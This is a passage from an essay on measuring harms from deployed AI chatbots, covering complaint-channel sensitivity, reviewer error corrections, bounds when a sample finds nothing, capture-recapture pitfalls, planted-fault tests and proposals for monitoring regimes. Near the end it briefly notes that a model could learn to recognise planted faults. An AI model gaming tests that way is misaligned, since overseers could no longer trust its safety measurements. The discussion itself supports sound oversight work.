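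When a weekly shift is large enough, Pinterest alerts a member of staff, relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect until someone has checked them, because labelling errors usually push the estimate of a rare violation upwards. That makes sense statistically, but a company that rechecks only rises will accept falls too readily. A sudden fall could mean that its AI judge has started missing harms, so it deserves the same check.

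**Keeping signals out of training** means that the company never rewards the model for doing well on them. The drawback is that developers want to use examples of harm to fix the model. One compromise is to split the findings at random, train on half and use the other half to check whether the fix worked. If harm falls only in the kinds of case the company trained on, the model has learned little beyond those cases. The company would also need fresh samples over time, because engineers learn from the reserved half even if the model isn't trained on it.

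### How many harms do 30 complaints represent?

Suppose reviewers read a random 20,000 of a million conversations and find 40 harms. That is a rate of 0.2%, which implies about 2,000 harms in the million. If the company received 30 complaints about harms of the same kind in those million conversations, then:

channel sensitivity = 30 / 2,000 = 1.5%

To be comparable with the sample, the complaints must concern the same million conversations and meet the same definition of harm, and staff must merge duplicates.

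Another random sample would have found a somewhat different number of harms. The 95% interval for a count of 40 is about 28.6 to 54.5, or 1,430 to 2,720 harms in the million, so complaints captured between 1.1% and 2.1% of those harms. To predict next month's sensitivity, the company must also allow for chance in the 30 complaints, which widens the range to roughly 0.9% to 2.4%.

These intervals assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. Let θ be the true rate of harm, r the share of harms that reviewers catch, and f the share of harmless conversations they wrongly flag. Dobi and colleagues use this formula for the rate that reviewers will measure:

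measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here is what the same 40 findings would mean with different reviewers:

| Reviewers' mistakes | Harms in the million | Channel sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1.5% |
| Miss half of all harms | 4,000 | 0.75% |
| Wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Both | 2,000 | 1.5% |

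In the last row, the total of 40 findings is right only because the 20 false ones happen to equal the 20 real harms the reviewers missed. A company that used those 40 conversations to decide what to fix would waste half its effort.

Removing false findings takes little work, because experts need to recheck only 40 conversations. Estimating the number of missed cases takes much more, because someone has to reread a random sample of the conversations that the reviewers cleared. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) checked everything its best detector had flagged in one set of conversations and found that 96.6% of the flags were correct. But without a representative sample of all responses, the paper could not estimate how many cases the detector had missed or how common the problem was.

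Correcting for average error rates can also fail if the errors cluster. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) studied AI models that label online comments and found that such a correction did not repair the distorted results. It recommends using the AI to choose which comments people should label, then basing the final estimate on those labels. The same problem could arise if an AI reviewer caught most harms in English but few in a minority language. An overall correction would hide the missed harms among speakers of that language, whose complaints the company was also least likely to receive.

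### What it means to find nothing

Finding no harm in a sample doesn't mean that there is none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers found no harms in 20,000 conversations, the rate could still be as high as 0.015%, or 150 harms in a million conversations. That limit assumes the reviewers would recognise every harm they saw, and it doubles to 0.03% if they would recognise only half.

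The choice of n can make a result look much more reassuring than it is. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company most of them work for. In a blinded review of 600 random conversations, clinicians found none in which Ash failed to provide crisis resources to a user who showed signs of suicide or self-harm risk. By the rule above, such failures could still affect up to 0.5% of conversations.

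But only six of the 600 conversations involved that kind of risk. With no failures in six, Ash could still be failing up to 39% of the users at risk. (The exact formula gives this figure, because 3/n is too rough for such a small n.)

A separate part of the audit, covering two batches totalling 20,000 conversations, was more reassuring. Clinicians used an AI judge's flags to find 80 risky conversations that Ash's safety software had missed, but the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In one of the other three, the user left positive feedback and said the urge to self-harm had gone, so a search of bad ratings would not have found the conversation.

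### Why overlapping reports can mislead

A company might hope to avoid reading a large random sample by comparing two reporting channels. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back and see what share of the next catch has marks. If the first channel finds n₁ harms, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

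total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The method works if a harm caught by one channel is no more or less likely to be caught by the other. Complaints and AI judges probably don't meet this condition, because both catch the obvious cases.

To see the effect, suppose the million conversations really contain 2,000 harms, of which 200 are obvious:

| | Obvious harms | Subtle harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
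| Found through complaints | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Found by an AI judge | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Found by both | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The formula gives 30 × 210 / 15 = 420 harms, when there are 2,000. The company would then think complaints capture 7% of harms, almost five times the true share of 1.5%.

Sorting the harms by type solves only part of the problem. The formula gives the right answer for obvious harms (25 × 120 / 15 = 200), but it gives no answer for subtle ones because the channels have no cases in common. The estimate can also be too high, because complaints may come mostly from angry users while the judge mostly finds harms that pleased people, which leaves little overlap. An overlap estimate far above the number of known harms is still a useful warning, but it can't replace a random sample.

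### What planted faults add

A random sample shows that complaints capture 1.5% of harms, but not why they miss the rest. Planted faults can show what share of faults users fail to notice. With the consent of 300 volunteers, a company could put a wrong subtotal into a practice spreadsheet for each of them and ask afterwards whether anything had looked wrong. If 60 had noticed the error, that would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 25%.

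If people notice real harms at the same rate, 7.5% of the harms they notice lead to a usable report (1.5 / 20). Even a perfect complaint system would then capture only 20% of harms, because people would not notice the rest. Capturing more would require helping users notice faults, for example by showing them where each figure came from.

The assumption that users notice real harms at the same rate as planted faults is weak. A fault that is safe to plant may be too trivial for people to care about, and volunteers who know about the test will look harder than usual. Asking whether anything looked wrong may also prompt people to say yes, so some volunteers should get a correct spreadsheet to measure false alarms. The results are probably more useful for comparisons. If users notice 20% of one kind of fault in one version and 10% in the next, they have probably either become less alert or found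 faults harder to spot because of how the new version presents its work.

A company should never plant errors in medical advice or in work that someone is about to use. It also has to exclude the test sessions from its training data and its counts of harm.

### What researchers have proposed

Published proposals mostly deal with one half of this problem, either measuring known harms well or learning about new ones.

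Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, concentrate on measurement. They note that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools have a plan for monitoring after release. Their proposal covers models that predict or diagnose, and deliberately leaves out language models. Analysts would first test whether the patients or the data had changed, then whether the model's performance had fallen by more than a preset tolerance, τ:

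performance before − performance after > τ

The tests would have known error rates, and further tests would look for groups of patients whom the model was failing.

The main obstacle is a shortage of cases with a known right answer. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 86% and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of showing that the fall exceeds the tolerance, analysts would need about 13,000 such cases from before the fall and another 13,000 from after it. With fewer, the test will often fail to raise an alarm, and a company might take the lack of an alarm as proof of safety. For a dangerous product, it would be better to reverse the burden of proof by requiring the company to show that any decline is smaller than the tolerance.

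Balendran and colleagues borrow more directly from drug safety. They propose detailed case reports, a shared vocabulary, periodic safety updates and documents that list each system's known harms by seriousness and frequency. A shared vocabulary would help to solve AI's problem with definitions, since hospitals can't pool reports if they use different words for the same fault. Their proposal covers investigation much better than Dolin and colleagues', but case reports alone can't supply the frequencies those documents would need.

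*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) proposes a government-run system for reporting harm from AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report others. The paper recommends starting with narrow definitions, as Sentinel did, because vague ones could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. The system is explicitly passive, so it would have the weaknesses of passive reporting. The voluntary reports matter most for discovering new harms, because the mandatory list can contain only harms that officials have already thought of.

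The US vaccine reporting system, which also relies on passive reports, shows the value of breaking them down by group. Early discussion of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination treated it as a general risk, but later analysis found it mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that sorting the reports by age and sex could have revealed this sooner.

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) propose monitoring each age group against its own baseline from the start. A rise in session length might be healthy for adults but a sign of dependency in teenagers, and an overall average would hide the difference. They want outside evaluators to do this work. They concede that separating the effects of AI from everything else in a person's life remains difficult.

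In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should link incident records to data on use and on wider social effects. They suggest requesting figures from companies that include the volume of use by industry and region, what people use each application for, and how far it can act through other tools. These figures could give regulators the missing denominators they need to turn incident counts into rates.

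These proposals complement each other. Reports and interviews can suggest which harms to define, random samples can measure them, and comparing versions can show whether an update made them worse. Nobody has yet shown that the combination works for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Privacy and cost

Random sampling means reading conversations from people who never complained, including some who confided things they have told nobody else. A company could ask a random group of users for permission, but those who refuse may be the ones with the most sensitive conversations. An AI judge could do most of the reading, though people would still have to check some of its decisions. Stein and colleagues suggest voluntary data donation or analysis methods that protect users' identities.

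Under an arrangement like Sentinel's, outside researchers could send a program to the company and get back totals, so they wouldn't necessarily need the raw conversations. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes a similar arrangement for AI medical devices. Hospitals would retest a device without seeing its code or showing the manufacturer patients' data. Totals can hide errors, as the first dabigatran comparison showed, so somebody independent should be able to inspect a few of the underlying conversations with the users' consent.

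Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. Reading 20,000 conversations at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours and cost about $100,000 at $60 an hour. Pinterest cut its costs more than tenfold by using AI to label the sample. It also breaks down a single daily sample by country, part of the site and age of content. A chatbot company could similarly check each sampled conversation for many kinds of harm.

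Monitoring is harder for small companies because the number of conversations they need to read depends on how rare the harm is and hardly at all on how many customers they have. A company with a million conversations a year has to read about as many of them as a company with a million an hour. Regulators could reasonably ask small companies for less precision, or let several that use the same model pool their samples.

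### Company incentives and measures that become targets

A company that looks for harm and finds 2,000 cases can seem worse than a competitor that only counts complaints and finds 30. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says the leading AI companies have incentives against transparency, whereas drug developers must give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation. Requiring every large developer to do the same kind of sampling for harm would remove much of the disadvantage of reporting honestly.

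Legal protection could help too. According to Gailmard and colleagues, people who report safety problems to the US aviation system get some protection from lawsuits and from penalties such as losing a flying certificate. It makes sense to protect a company that measures harm carefully, but the company should still face the consequences if it ignores the results.

Outsiders need money and expertise as well as access. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget was $10 million, tiny compared with the resources of the companies it dealt with. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right. One solution is for companies to pay a levy to a public body that chooses the evaluators.

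Even a good active measure can mislead when a company uses it to choose which version to release. Suppose a company tests 20 candidate versions that are all equally harmful, reads 20,000 conversations from each and releases the one with the fewest findings. The average version will have 40 findings, but the chosen version will typically have fewer than 30 by luck alone, so it will look at least a quarter safer than average. The company can correct this by measuring the chosen version again on a fresh sample.

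Fresh samples don't help if a company narrows its definition of harm until the number looks good, or if a model learns to recognise planted faults. Williams and Scurrell warn that audits can become rituals that produce documents without making anyone safer. An outside body should therefore choose some of the samples and definitions. It should also change some tests without notice and keep others the same so that results stay comparable over time.
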